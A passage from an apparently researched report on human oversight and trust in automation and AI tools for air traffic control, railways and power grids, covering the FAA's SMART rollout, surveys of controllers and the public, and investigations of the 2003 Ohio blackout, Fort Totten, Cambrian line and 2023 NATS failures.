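Local knowledge also takes time to build, and it goes out of date. A conflict tool that works by fixed rules keeps the same weaknesses, but if a developer retrains an agent, its weaknesses may change, and a watch's stories about the old version could become misleading. Between Hawk's two assessments, for example, its developers changed how early it detected conflicts. Such changes would be safer if controllers learned what behaves differently, and practised with it, before they used it in live traffic.

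Procter and Rouncefield expect agents either to advise controllers or to run a sector under a controller's supervision. Supervision carries a greater risk of lost skill. UK controllers must control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified for their sectors. If agents took over much of the traffic, regulators would have to decide whether supervision counts towards those hours. The researchers suggest rotating roles, continuing hands-on control and teaching controllers the agents' limits.

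An agent could earn some institutional trust by passing an assessment such as Machine Basic Training. Replacing the mutual adjustment between colleagues would be harder, because an agent that cannot detect when a neighbouring controller is overloaded cannot adjust by becoming more formal. The ethnography also helps explain why the controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon judged them by professional standards as well as by results.

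### The FAA's SMART tool

The largest recent introduction of AI into air traffic management began on 21 September 2026, when the FAA started limited use of SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. Air Space Intelligence built the tool under a 12-year, $875 million contract awarded in June. The contract also covers the new data system for the FAA's national command centre, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, although reports usually give the full sum as the price of SMART.

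SMART works mainly before aircraft take off. It combines about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will exceed what the airspace can handle. It then suggests different routes or departure times. In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in CBS News' *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers* that the software can predict a bottleneck 45 days ahead, so that, for example, some flights can be moved five, seven or ten minutes earlier to remove it.

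FAA staff review each suggestion from the software, and the leaders of local control facilities can accept or decline it, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. The software does not instruct aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for separation. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety. In control-room terms, the software assists with planning. A bad suggestion would most likely cause a delay or a badly timed burst of traffic, which controllers would have to manage.

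The people who accept the advice are therefore different from those who work with its consequences. A facility manager might welcome a plan that saves fuel but sends ten extra aircraft through the sector of the controllers on duty at a difficult time. A survey of managers would show high acceptance but not the effect on the controllers' workload.

The chief executives of United, Delta, American and Southwest all praised SMART at its launch, and their trade association called it one of the FAA's boldest initiatives in decades. The controllers' union told WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) that it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART and so could not say how it would affect its members. Dave Riley, a retired controller, was not worried about safety, since people still keep aircraft apart, but doubted that the tool would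 do much about the shortage of controllers.

On 9 October, members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend SMART. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), they wrote that some safety staff had learned of the launch only days beforehand or not at all, and that Congress had seen no test reports. They cited research on automation bias among overworked staff. They also asked how much weight staff should give the tool's suggestions, whether controllers can override a suggestion after a local manager has accepted it, and whether the FAA records each acceptance and refusal.

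### Nationwide expansion

Duffy had promised at the launch to "slow roll" the tool. On 10 November, day 50 of a planned 90-day validation period, the FAA extended it to all 22 en route centres. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* that the extension came despite Congress's earlier concerns.

AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports an FAA statement from the same day that SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights since September, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. The total is 30 hours and about 14,000 gallons, from fewer than four flights a day. This is a reasonable number of flights for a cautious start in one region, but a small basis for a decision about the whole country. The savings must also be estimates, because no aircraft flew both routes. The count of rerouted flights does not show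 how many suggestions staff turned down, or whether any accepted suggestion made matters worse.

Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped flights nationwide for nearly five hours. According to Boston 25 News' *Senate Democrats demand clear-cut answers on what caused grounding of planes*, a new router that a contractor had installed in Arkansas flooded the old telecommunications network with connection attempts, disrupting radio and radar at 17 of the 22 centres. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor and says that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, though critics mentioned the expansion and the stoppage together.

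Twenty-four House Democrats objected on 24 November to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, their letter also cited reports of possible retaliation against FAA employees who had raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment to the press and said it would answer the lawmakers directly. If the reports are true, the tool's validation will look better than it should, because staff who fear punishment will not report its mistakes.

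FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the decision before a House subcommittee on 1 December. In MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*, he says the agency is still validating SMART with airlines, which use it to find better routes for their flight plans. He says the FAA expanded the trial because aviation companies wanted to test other parts of the country. Bedford described a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather information showed and forced 19 flights bound for Washington's Reagan airport to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route the flights around it. The FAA could check this by running the tool on the data available that day to see what it would have recommended and when.

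Representative Rick Larsen was not satisfied by the assurance that controllers' procedures are unchanged, and told the hearing that aviation unions said the opposite. Another member, Hank Johnson, asked which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford replied that a safety officer was working with the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems, but he named no benchmark. Separation from those systems limits the direct harm a fault can do, but it does not show that the advice is good or that staff reject bad advice. The 90 days end on about 20 December. People outside the FAA could judge the result if they had a count of accepted and rejected suggestions, with the delay that followed each.

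## Surveys of controllers, other staff and the public

Researchers can use surveys to ask about systems that do not exist yet and to question people who never enter a control room, whereas they can observe only systems that operators already use. The answers depend heavily on who gives them. A controller would have to work with the AI, an aircraft engineer would not, and a passenger would depend on it without seeing it.

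### Controllers who distrust AI

Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers for a doctorate in aviation law at the University of Cape Town. In *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance*, Hendrikse (2025) reports that most of the controllers did not trust AI or believe that it could control traffic without a controller's input, but that none of them could say how air traffic management currently uses AI.

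The doctorate is South African, but the controllers surveyed also came from the United States, Canada, Europe, the UK, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hendrikse's August 2026 article on allAfrica. The survey was qualitative, and Hendrikse's summaries don't give the number of respondents, so "most" cannot be read as a percentage of controllers in any country.

The two answers are compatible, because a controller can doubt that software could do the whole job and also not know where it is already in use. In the University of Cape Town's *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (2025), Hendrikse describes the distrust more narrowly, as doubt that AI can manage air traffic independently. The same controllers might be happy to use a tool that only advised them.

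Some may also have known of no AI in their work because there was none, since many control room tools run on rules or optimisation. But if nobody could name an AI tool, their distrust probably did not come from using one. In Lee and See's terms, they had little information about AI's performance or process, and may have relied on its general reputation.

They knew much more about ordinary automation. Most said their automated systems did not work with one another and that they used workarounds, which Hendrikse links to incidents such as reduced separation between aircraft. They also said their workload rose sharply when automation failed. These answers are better evidence than their predictions about AI because they describe the respondents' own jobs. Whether the respondents also reported complacency and fading skills is less clear, because the thesis abstract attributes these findings to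 a review of earlier research, while the allAfrica article lists them among the survey results.

Hendrikse asked why reported incidents rose in South Africa while the country was automating its air traffic services. In 2021–22, general aviation accidents rose by 69% and incidents by 77% from the year before. Controllers' incident and hazard reports increased significantly in 2023–24.

This timing does not show that automation caused the increase. The pandemic had sharply reduced flying the year before, so accidents could rise steeply as traffic returned. General aviation is largely private flying and training, much of it with little involvement from controllers. More reports from controllers could mean more incidents or a greater willingness to report them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare incidents per flight before and after each new system was introduced,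 and have the same figures for centres that kept their old one. Hendrikse also points to the way controllers, systems and regulations interact, rather than blaming the technology alone.

### EASA's eight scenarios

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) surveyed a broader group of professionals. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports that the three-week survey closed in January 2024 with 231 valid responses. Respondents had to work in aviation and have some link to AI. About 76% said they worked directly with AI systems, and 17% worked for national aviation authorities. The published profile of respondents does not give the number of controllers, so the results are best read as the views of industry staff with an interest in AI.

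Respondents read eight hypothetical stories, on subjects from aircraft maintenance to the allocation of airport terminals, and rated their comfort, trust and acceptance for each from 1 to 7. The average across all three ratings was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint. EASA's press summary presents this figure as acceptance, but acceptance alone averaged 4.34.

Of the 231 respondents, 171 (74%) gave at least one of the eight scenarios an acceptance rating of 3 or lower, though Berlenga also describes this share as two thirds. One low rating was enough to be counted, so the figure does not mean that 74% reject AI in aviation. If 16% of people rejected each scenario, independently of their other answers, about 75% would reject at least one.

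Two of the scenarios concern air traffic control in 2035. In the first, an AI system has long kept aircraft apart by itself. Controllers supervise it, train in a simulator every three months and intervene about once a year. A cyberattack disables the system on a busy day, and the respondent has to take over. In the second, a "digital executive" controller resolves conflicts and speaks to pilots, while the respondent plans how traffic enters and leaves the sector.

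| | Taking over after the cyberattack | Working with the digital controller |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 3.52 | 4.78 |
| Trust | 3.69 | 4.59 |
| Acceptance | 3.65 | 4.78 |
| Share who did not accept | 49% | 20% |
| What the trust question asked about | The respondent's own skills without the AI | Whether the AI could ensure safety as well as a human controller |

The AI gives instructions to aircraft in both stories, so the difference between advice and autonomy can't explain the gap in the ratings. The cyberattack story received the lowest ratings of all eight, but its questions asked how ready respondents were to work without the AI. Berlenga concludes that professionals are uncomfortable with AI replacing them in air traffic control, which goes further than these questions support. The ratings do show that many respondents share Bainbridge's worry that skills fade without use. In their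 written comments on this story, respondents asked for regular manual practice more often than anything else. Those who had never been controllers also had to rate skills they did not have, which probably lowered the scores.

Berlenga asked people who rejected a scenario to explain why, and split their comments into 2,395 points. About 30% concerned the AI system itself, such as its performance or the lack of clear limits on where it should operate. Another 28% concerned effects on people, 11% the use of personal data and 6% aviation safety. The safety figure is misleadingly low because worries about poor performance are often also worries about safety. The choice of scenarios also affected the ranking, as nearly a quarter of the points came from one in which an AI monitors a pilot's body for signs of high workload.

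Respondents had firmer views on blame. Berlenga asked who should be held accountable if the digital controller failed and two aircraft came too close together. Of the respondents, 39% chose the company that provides the air traffic service, 27% chose the authority that approves or oversees the system, and only 6% chose the human planner. One respondent was less confident that planners would avoid blame in practice: "I would fear that any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". Nearly everyone (98%) wanted regulation to settle who is accountable.

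### What professional associations ask for

An association's official position may be quite different from its members' opinions. In a 2024 working paper, the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, expects that AI might fundamentally change controllers' work. It does not oppose the technology, but says that it must be able to influence research. A working group had already met more than 36 times to prepare guidance for the federation and its member associations. The American controllers' union had a similar complaint about SMART, which the FAA introduced without involving the union.

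Pilots have an interest too, because they would receive a digital controller's instructions. *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the European and international pilots' associations (ECA and IFALPA), covers calibrated trust, human-centred design, training and accountability, with particular attention to professionals' rights over their data. According to de Vos's summary of the paper in *AI Must Support, Not Replace* (2026), the associations want AI to support human decisions and people to keep the final authority. The digital controller in EASA's survey would be hard to reconcile with that position because it instructs aircraft without human approval, yet 58% of EASA's respondents accepted it.

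None of these bodies represents train dispatchers or grid operators, whose jobs AI would change in other ways. TenneT's trust questionnaire is more direct evidence about grid operators than an aviation union's position, although only eight people answered it.

### Two British polls

Public opinion of AI in air traffic control can look favourable or hostile depending on the question. The air traffic control company NATS commissions a yearly poll from the research company Ipsos. NATS's *Aviation Index 2025* (2025) reports that half of the 1,217 UK adults who answered online on 9 and 10 April 2025 backed the use of AI in "managing air traffic and flight routing". Of the 1,220 adults polled between 17 and 21 April 2026, 76% were uncomfortable with "AI managing air traffic control without human oversight", according to NATS's *Public sees aviation as vital to UK economy and global connectivity*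 (2026).

The 2025 figure measures support, while the 2026 item measures comfort and mentions the absence of human oversight, so these answers do not show that the public turned against AI in a year. A person could easily hold both views, and at least 26% of adults must do so if opinion stayed the same between the polls (50 + 76 − 100). NATS interprets the 2025 result as support "as long as human oversight is retained". This is plausible, but the 2025 report does not print the question, so readers cannot tell whether it mentioned oversight.

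The 2025 poll also asked people to choose from a list of possible disadvantages of AI in transport and travel. The most common choice was public safety (49%), followed by insufficient human oversight, job losses, and people losing skills or relying too much on technology (48% each). Only 29% chose not understanding how decisions are made. The public seems to worry more about human oversight than about transparency. That is reasonable for passengers, who would never see an explanation and have to rely on someone else to check it.

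### AI that advises and AI that decides

An experiment by Mei, Cannon and colleagues (2025), *Public trust and blame attribution in human-AI interactions*, is a better test of whether people distinguish advice from control. It randomly assigned 988 UK adults to one of three arrangements. Participants rated a human and an AI operator from 1 to 10 on questions such as "how much do you trust the operator?" and on how much they would blame each for a failure. They did this for both air traffic control and driving, in random order.

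| Arrangement | Who controls the traffic | The failure | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | The human, using the AI's analysis | The human misjudges because the AI miscalculated | The AI |
| AI trainee | The AI, under human supervision | The AI misjudges and the supervisor does not step in | The human |
| AI manager | The AI alone | The AI misjudges | The AI |

In air traffic control, participants rated their trust in the human at about 8.8 and in the AI at about 6.3. Whether the AI was a tool, trainee or manager made very little difference. Average trust was 0.26 points lower with the AI trainee than with the AI tool, and 0.14 points lower with the AI manager, though the second difference was not statistically significant. These averages combine the ratings of the human and the AI, so small changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

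This seems to conflict with the NATS polls, but each participant in the experiment saw only one arrangement and so could not compare it with another. The 2026 poll item explicitly mentioned the absence of a human. People may care much more about oversight when a question mentions it than when they are simply rating "the AI". Ipsos could test this by asking half of its sample about AI supervised by a controller and the other half about unsupervised AI, with otherwise identical wording.

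Participants blamed the human more only when the human was supposed to supervise the AI. They would therefore probably hold a controller responsible for failing to catch an AI's mistake, whereas the professionals in EASA's survey mostly wanted to hold organisations accountable. The comparison is loose because the human planner in EASA's survey shared the work with the AI but did not supervise it.

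A failure reduced trust in both the human and the AI operator, even after participants learned that the cause had been fixed. Trust in the human fell from about 8.8 to 7.3, and trust in the AI from 6.3 to 5.0. The drop was slightly larger for the human, although Mei and colleagues suggest in their discussion that the failure damaged trust in the AI more. Participants still trusted a human who had just failed more than an AI that had not.

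EASA has planned a public survey that should distinguish more clearly between AI that gives advice and AI that makes decisions. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, a Romanian news report, describes five scenarios, including the management of air traffic before take-off. EASA wants to know whether people would let AI recommend or decide, and whether they think operators must always be able to intervene. The answers will inform its guidance but will not determine whether it certifies a system.

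Opinions about air traffic control may not carry over to driverless trains or electricity grids. Mei and colleagues' participants trusted a human driver about a point less than a human controller, and expected more years of training for controllers. Passengers can picture a driverless train, and may have travelled on one, but few people have any idea how a grid operator works.

### From stated trust to behaviour

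Respondents asked about "AI" have to decide for themselves which system they are judging. Mei and colleagues asked a separate sample of 301 UK adults how aware they were of AI in each field. Average awareness was about 3 out of 10 for air traffic control, compared with 5.7 for driving, so most people rating AI in air traffic control had barely heard of it.

If a survey asks about trust in AI without naming a system, the average score can change even when nobody's opinion of any system does. Suppose every controller would give an advisory tool 6 out of 7 for trust and an autonomous system 2. If 70% of them think of the advisory tool when they answer and the rest think of the autonomous system, the average is 4.8. If news coverage leads 70% to think of the autonomous system a year later, the average falls to 3.2. A manager might conclude that controllers had turned against AI, although they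 would all still give the advisory tool a 6.

General attitudes to AI can also differ from attitudes to a particular use. Scribner (2026), in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, reports that specific uses make sceptics more trusting of AI. Hendrikse's controllers might likewise judge a conflict detection tool by how often it was right on their own sector, with little regard to their opinion of AI in general. Use can also differ from trust, as the British signallers kept Automatic Route Setting switched on although their overall trust in it was neutral.

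Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures only what people say, and recommend behavioural experiments. A more useful survey for operators would name the tool, describe what it may do without approval, and ask the same people again after several months of use. Researchers could then compare each person's answers with which advice they accepted or rejected, and whether that advice was good.

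Passengers have much less opportunity to act on their opinions. They cannot choose a flight by the software its controllers use, and 89% of respondents to the 2025 NATS poll said cost was important in deciding whether to fly. Many people who dislike unsupervised AI would probably keep flying if fares stayed the same, so ticket sales would be poor evidence that they had accepted it.

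## Accident and failure investigations

After an accident, investigators can compare what a system did with what its operators saw and did. The four failures described here involved conventional software and electronics, not machine learning, so they show how people and automation fail together but not how machine-learning systems fail. Official investigators examined each one, which is important since timing alone can mislead about the cause, as with the FAA's stoppage soon after it expanded SMART.

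### Ohio's silent alarms, 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. It began in Ohio, where operators at the electricity company FirstEnergy had lost their control-room alarms almost two hours earlier without knowing it. The following sequence comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

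Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing a single alarm. New data piled up behind it, and no further alarms sounded or printed. The rest of the control system still collected valid measurements, so operators could have looked up the state of any line, but no alert prompted them to. The server running the alarms failed at 14:41. The stalled program then moved to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Some paper charts showed flat lines, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

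The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who had restarted the main server by 15:08. Their diagnostics showed every process running, so they assumed the problem was over. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked again, and the alarms were still frozen.

The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. At 14:32 a neighbouring company, AEP, telephoned about a shared line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy had no record of it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site. The operator replied that FirstEnergy had received no alarms and saw no problem. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three major lines failed. At least two of them had touched trees while carrying less than their emergency limits. A nuclear plant reported voltage spikes, and one operator suggested that the trouble must be "somebody else's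 problem". No operator told the computer staff that something was seriously wrong until 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

Dismissing AEP's first call was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the alarms have stopped working. In any hour there is a 1% chance of a real line failure and a 0.1% chance that a neighbour reports one by mistake. A report with no matching alarm is then 11 times as likely if the alarms are not working (1.1% against 0.1%), which raises the chance that they are not working to only about 1%. If equipment at the site would confirm every real failure but only one in 100 mistaken reports, the confirmation in the second call raises that chance to about 50%. The operator should then check the switch positions, which the screen still showed correctly. FirstEnergy's operators did so only after a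 later call from AEP.

The regional coordinator, Midwest ISO, was supposed to provide a second view of the grid, but its software for estimating the state of the network produced no usable results until 15:41. As a result, neither control room could correct the other in time.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the North American reliability council NERC, traces the blackout to decisions and failures to act by people and organisations, rather than to the alarm processor or the trees. The joint task force made 46 recommendations, with mandatory reliability rules at the top, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) lists better training and certification for operators among them. The investigation also found two gaps in what operators could see: FirstEnergy's system could not warn them when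 its alarms failed, and the control room had no wall map of the grid, which many other control rooms had.

### The train that disappeared at Fort Totten, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train hit the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) attributes the collision to a faulty track circuit and to the metro's failure to use a test that would have found the fault.

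A track circuit detects trains by sending an electrical signal through the rails of one section of track to a receiver. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the receiver reports the section as empty if the signal arrives and occupied if it doesn't. At Fort Totten, an unwanted oscillation in the electronics travelled from the transmitter to the receiver through the equipment racks. It resembled the real signal closely enough for the receiver to report empty track when a train was there.

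This began on 17 June, after technicians replaced a component and raised the transmitter's power. For five days the circuit detected almost no trains. An undetected train received no speed commands and began to brake, but it normally had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected it again. Drivers did not report the problem because brief losses of speed commands were common.

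On 22 June, train 214 was following another train closely. Its driver was operating it manually and entered the faulty section at about 25 mph, below the authorised 45 mph, so it stopped entirely inside the section. The next train, number 112, was running automatically. Its speed command dropped to zero for 39 seconds, then returned to 55 mph, and it accelerated towards train 214, which the control system could not detect.

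A curve and a fence hid the stationary train from the driver of train 112. She had told passengers that there was a train ahead, probably because that was the usual reason for stopping. When her own train moved off, she would naturally have assumed that the one ahead had left. The NTSB cites research on how people tend to miss failures of automation they trust, but her beliefs can only be inferred. The collision can be explained without complacency, because she applied the emergency brake but did not have enough time to stop once the other train was in full view.

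The control centre had information about the fault, but in a form that nobody could use. Its software produced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, or one every 76 seconds, and cleared any that nobody acknowledged within a minute. If a train disappeared from the track data for 30 seconds, the software deleted it from the display without an alarm, because faulty circuits often created "ghost" trains. The NTSB concluded that controllers could not have known about the coming collision. About 100 of the network's 3,000 circuits caused most of the alarms, so repairing those circuits could have made the remaining alarms far more informative.

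In 2005, a similar fault had led to two near-collisions close to Rosslyn station. The metro's engineers developed a better test for track circuits, but none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed after Fort Totten knew about it.

The NTSB urged the metro to add software that raises an alert when a train disappears from the track data, so that staff can stop or slow other trains at once. This check would be separate from the existing protection, which used only current readings and not where trains had been a moment earlier. The NTSB also recommended replacing the faulty type of equipment and letting employees report problems without fear of punishment. After the accident, the metro switched all its trains to manual driving, but this was not an independent safeguard because drivers still received speed commands based on the same track circuits.

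### A check that relied on the failed software, 2017

The Cambrian line in Wales has no conventional lineside signals. Since 2011, a control centre has sent each train its permission to move and its speed limit, and equipment on board enforces them. On 20 October 2017, a train travelled at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction that was meant to give people at a level crossing enough time to see trains coming. Nobody was hurt. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), explains how the data for seven such restrictions was lost.

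The main signalling computer had restarted automatically the night before, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. It kept temporary speed restrictions in memory that a restart erased, so a second computer had to send them again. Part of the second computer's software had failed, probably because of a corrupted database, so the restrictions were not sent again. The same part updated the signallers' display, which went on showing old data. Every restriction appeared with a green flag, indicating it was in force.

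The second computer met a lower safety standard than the system as a whole required, so the designers relied on signallers to catch any mistakes it made. After each restart, signallers had to compare the display with a printed list before they let trains move. That night the display matched the list, and the software wrongly enabled the button for resuming service. An error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

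The check was weaker than it seemed because the computer and the display could fail together. Suppose the computer fails to send the restrictions after one restart in 1,000, and signallers with a correct display miss this one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, trains run without restrictions after one restart in 100,000. If one computer failure in ten also freezes the display, the probability rises to 0.001 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.000109, or about one restart in 9,200. On the Cambrian line a single fault caused both failures, so the check gave no protection against it.

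An AI tool that explains its own advice could have the same weakness. If the same software chooses a switching plan and calculates the line loads on the operator's screen, an error in its grid model will affect both, and the operator can approve a bad plan even after studying the screen carefully.

Drivers were the last people who could notice that a temporary speed restriction was missing from the cab display. They had to read about these restrictions in weekly notices and report any that the display didn't show. The first three drivers that morning reported nothing, and the fourth reported a fault after passing through the restriction, about 11 hours after the restart. RAIB suggests that staff rely so heavily on the speed displayed in the cab that it may override what they remember from the notices.

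Signallers and drivers then switched to verbal and written instructions while technicians tried to reload the data. Normal operation resumed at 15:50, after staff had re-entered the restrictions and a test train had confirmed them at reduced speed. While restoring the system, staff lost computer logs that might have established the cause with certainty.

RAIB made five recommendations, including better safety checks when railways buy complex software and a technical fix so that signallers would no longer need to verify the restrictions. In March 2024, the rail regulator closed the recommendation for a fix, according to *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024). In the meantime, the control centre had staff check the restrictions against a separate data logger after each restart. In a RAIB statement, chief inspector Simon French said that digital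 railways must detect their own failures and report them to signallers.

### One flight plan stops two computers, 2023

In Britain on 28 August 2023, NATS's software for processing flight plans and its backup both shut down within about 20 seconds, so the failure was obvious almost immediately. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK's Civil Aviation Authority commissioned, traces the shutdown to a single flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

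The software had to find the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. It found the entry point, then rejected two possible exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, with the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

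The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and also disconnected, because a second computer protects against a hardware fault but not against an error that both computers will make. Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* describes the flight plan as incorrectly formatted, but the review found that it fully complied with international rules.

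Staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, compared with up to 800 at typical busy times. The main centre at Swanwick had seven terminals for this work. The Prestwick centre also had terminals, but its staff had not trained to enter complete plans. These figures imply that each Swanwick terminal handled a plan about every seven minutes. At that pace, 800 plans an hour would take more than 90 terminals and the people to operate them, a gap that practice could not realistically close.

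NATS therefore limited the number of flights. The CAA review found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure, so the manual fallback kept people safe, though it could not handle the normal volume of traffic. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and probably cost £75 million to £100 million. Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* states that 300,000 people had flights cancelled.

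The engineers knew that processing had stopped but still had to find out how to restore it. Newswav's *Engineer’s password problem contributed to air traffic control failure* (2024) reports that a junior engineer on site began checks immediately, and that nobody contacted a more senior engineer for 34 minutes. The senior engineer's login details were then difficult to verify.

The review made 34 recommendations, most of them about recovery and communication. The Independent (2024) reports that they included earlier warnings to airlines and a review of contingency arrangements, and Computer Weekly adds that the review told NATS to involve suppliers sooner. According to Airport Technology, NATS also wrote an instruction for restarting the software quickly and added filters to keep out similar flight plans. The system already passed a few rejected plans to staff for correction every day. If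 it had treated this plan the same way, handling it might have taken a few minutes at one terminal.

### Better displays, independent checks or manual fallback

The four failures differ most in how long they stayed hidden and in whether a more attentive operator could have helped.

| Failure | Time before operating staff knew | Could they have noticed sooner? | Main need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2003 | 88 minutes | Yes, correct data were still on the screens | A display that reports its own failure |
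| Fort Totten, 2009 | Five days, until the collision | Not the driver or controllers | An independent check for lost trains |
| Cambrian line, 2017 | About 11 hours | The drivers could, but not the signallers | An independent check of the data sent to trains |
| UK flight plans, 2023 | Almost none | No | Faster recovery and a practised fallback |

Better displays would have helped most in Ohio, where the operators had accurate measurements but did not know they needed to look for them. At Fort Totten, a clearer screen would still have relied on the faulty track circuit. On the Cambrian line, the display was already clear, which made the false information more convincing. Transparency helps operators only if the information on the screen is true, and a system cannot guarantee this if it checks that information using the part that has failed.

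The signallers on the Cambrian line carried out the required check correctly, but they needed a second source of information, such as the data logger that staff later used. Giving a person formal responsibility for oversight, as some AI laws do, would not have made the check more effective.

Manual fallback works only after someone recognises the failure. FirstEnergy's operators could have monitored the grid without alarms by checking their screens one at a time, but they did not know the alarms had failed. The Cambrian staff switched to verbal and written instructions once they knew about the fault, and NATS's staff entered flight plans by hand. Both fallbacks were much slower than the automation. A control room therefore needs to practise both working by hand and reducing traffic to a level people can handle.

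### A blackout that automation might have contained

The Ohio blackout also shows how automation can protect a network from human mistakes. FirstEnergy's operators could have cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid, but they did not understand the danger in time. In simulations, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force removed 500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, then another 500 MW, before the third major line failed. That line might have failed anyway because it was already touching a tree, but the investigators concluded that reducing demand would have kept a fourth line, Sammis–Star, in service. The loss of Sammis–Star just before 16:06 began the cascade that blacked out 61,800 MW of demand, so disconnecting less than 2% of that amount might have kept the rest supplied.

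Some other parts of North America already had equipment that disconnects customers automatically when voltage falls too far, without needing an operator to notice a problem, answer a telephone or decide whom to believe. Northern Ohio had little of this equipment. The simulations do not prove that it would have worked, because the result depends on its settings. Before the third line failed, voltage at one important substation was still at 91.7% of normal, so equipment set to act at 90% would not yet have responded there.

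Rail investigators have also recommended more automation after communication between people failed. In January 2025, trains in south Wales exceeded temporary speed restrictions. RAIB's *Overspeeds in blanket speed restrictions, south Wales, 27 January 2025* (2025) stresses the need for reliable ways to tell drivers and signallers about such restrictions, and suggests reinforcing these messages with automatic radio broadcasts. The Cambrian system normally goes further by enforcing the limit even if a driver has forgotten it. Its failure in 2017 is a reason to check the data it sends rather than to rely on drivers' memories.

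### What accident records leave out

Investigators study cases where something went wrong, so their reports cannot show how often automation works. If automatic brakes stopped 990 of 1,000 trains that would otherwise have passed a red signal, the accident files would contain only the ten failures. Someone who read only those files might conclude that the railway would be safer without the brakes.

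Other records can supply some of the missing information. If the Cambrian computer restarted 10 to 12 times a year, it restarted roughly 40 times between 2014, when the first of the seven restrictions was introduced, and the incident in 2017. One known failure in about 40 restarts is poor for a safety system, but the restrictions probably reloaded correctly most of the time.

Accident files can also make automation look safer than it is, because failures that nobody notices go unreported until they cause harm. The circuit at Fort Totten missed almost every train for five days but caused only one collision. Archived data showed that the circuit near Rosslyn had been faulty since at least 1988, 17 years before the near-collisions there.

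Hindsight also distorts investigations, because investigators know which call or alarm mattered, while the operators had to pick it out from everything else. The phone calls to FirstEnergy form a clear pattern on a timeline, but they came from different people about different equipment. To judge whether operators should have understood them, investigators would need to know how often similar calls had turned out to be harmless.

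The NTSB recommended that the Washington metro regularly review its operating data and employees' safety reports, without waiting for an accident. Grid companies and air traffic services could review data and staff reports about their AI tools in the same way. They could then compare the number of successes and near misses with the failures that official investigators examine.

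## Design methods that turn the concerns into requirements

Designers have to specify checks before an accident shows which ones are needed. A requirement such as "Operators must be able to trust the system" is little help to them, because engineers cannot build trust directly and testers cannot tell whether a tool meets the requirement. Several research groups, many of them in the AI4REALNET project, have proposed ways to break such goals down into functions, displays and procedures.

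### Three views of one system

Leyli-abadi and colleagues developed the AI4REALNET framework for all three networks, using an engineering method called ARCADIA. Designers describe the system from three angles before they build it.

The operational view sets the system's boundary and covers everything around it: operators, supervisors, regulators, simulators and physical conditions. For a grid tool, designers might note that operators also receive telephone calls from neighbouring companies, which the software has no information about.

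The functional view covers what the system has to do. Leyli-abadi and colleagues count eight functions, although their description lists nine activities:

- working out the current situation
- anticipating events
- communicating with the operator
- collecting feedback on its help
- selecting how the human and the AI divide the work
- learning from the operator's actions
- helping with decisions
- checking compliance with regulations
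- monitoring the AI for unusual behaviour

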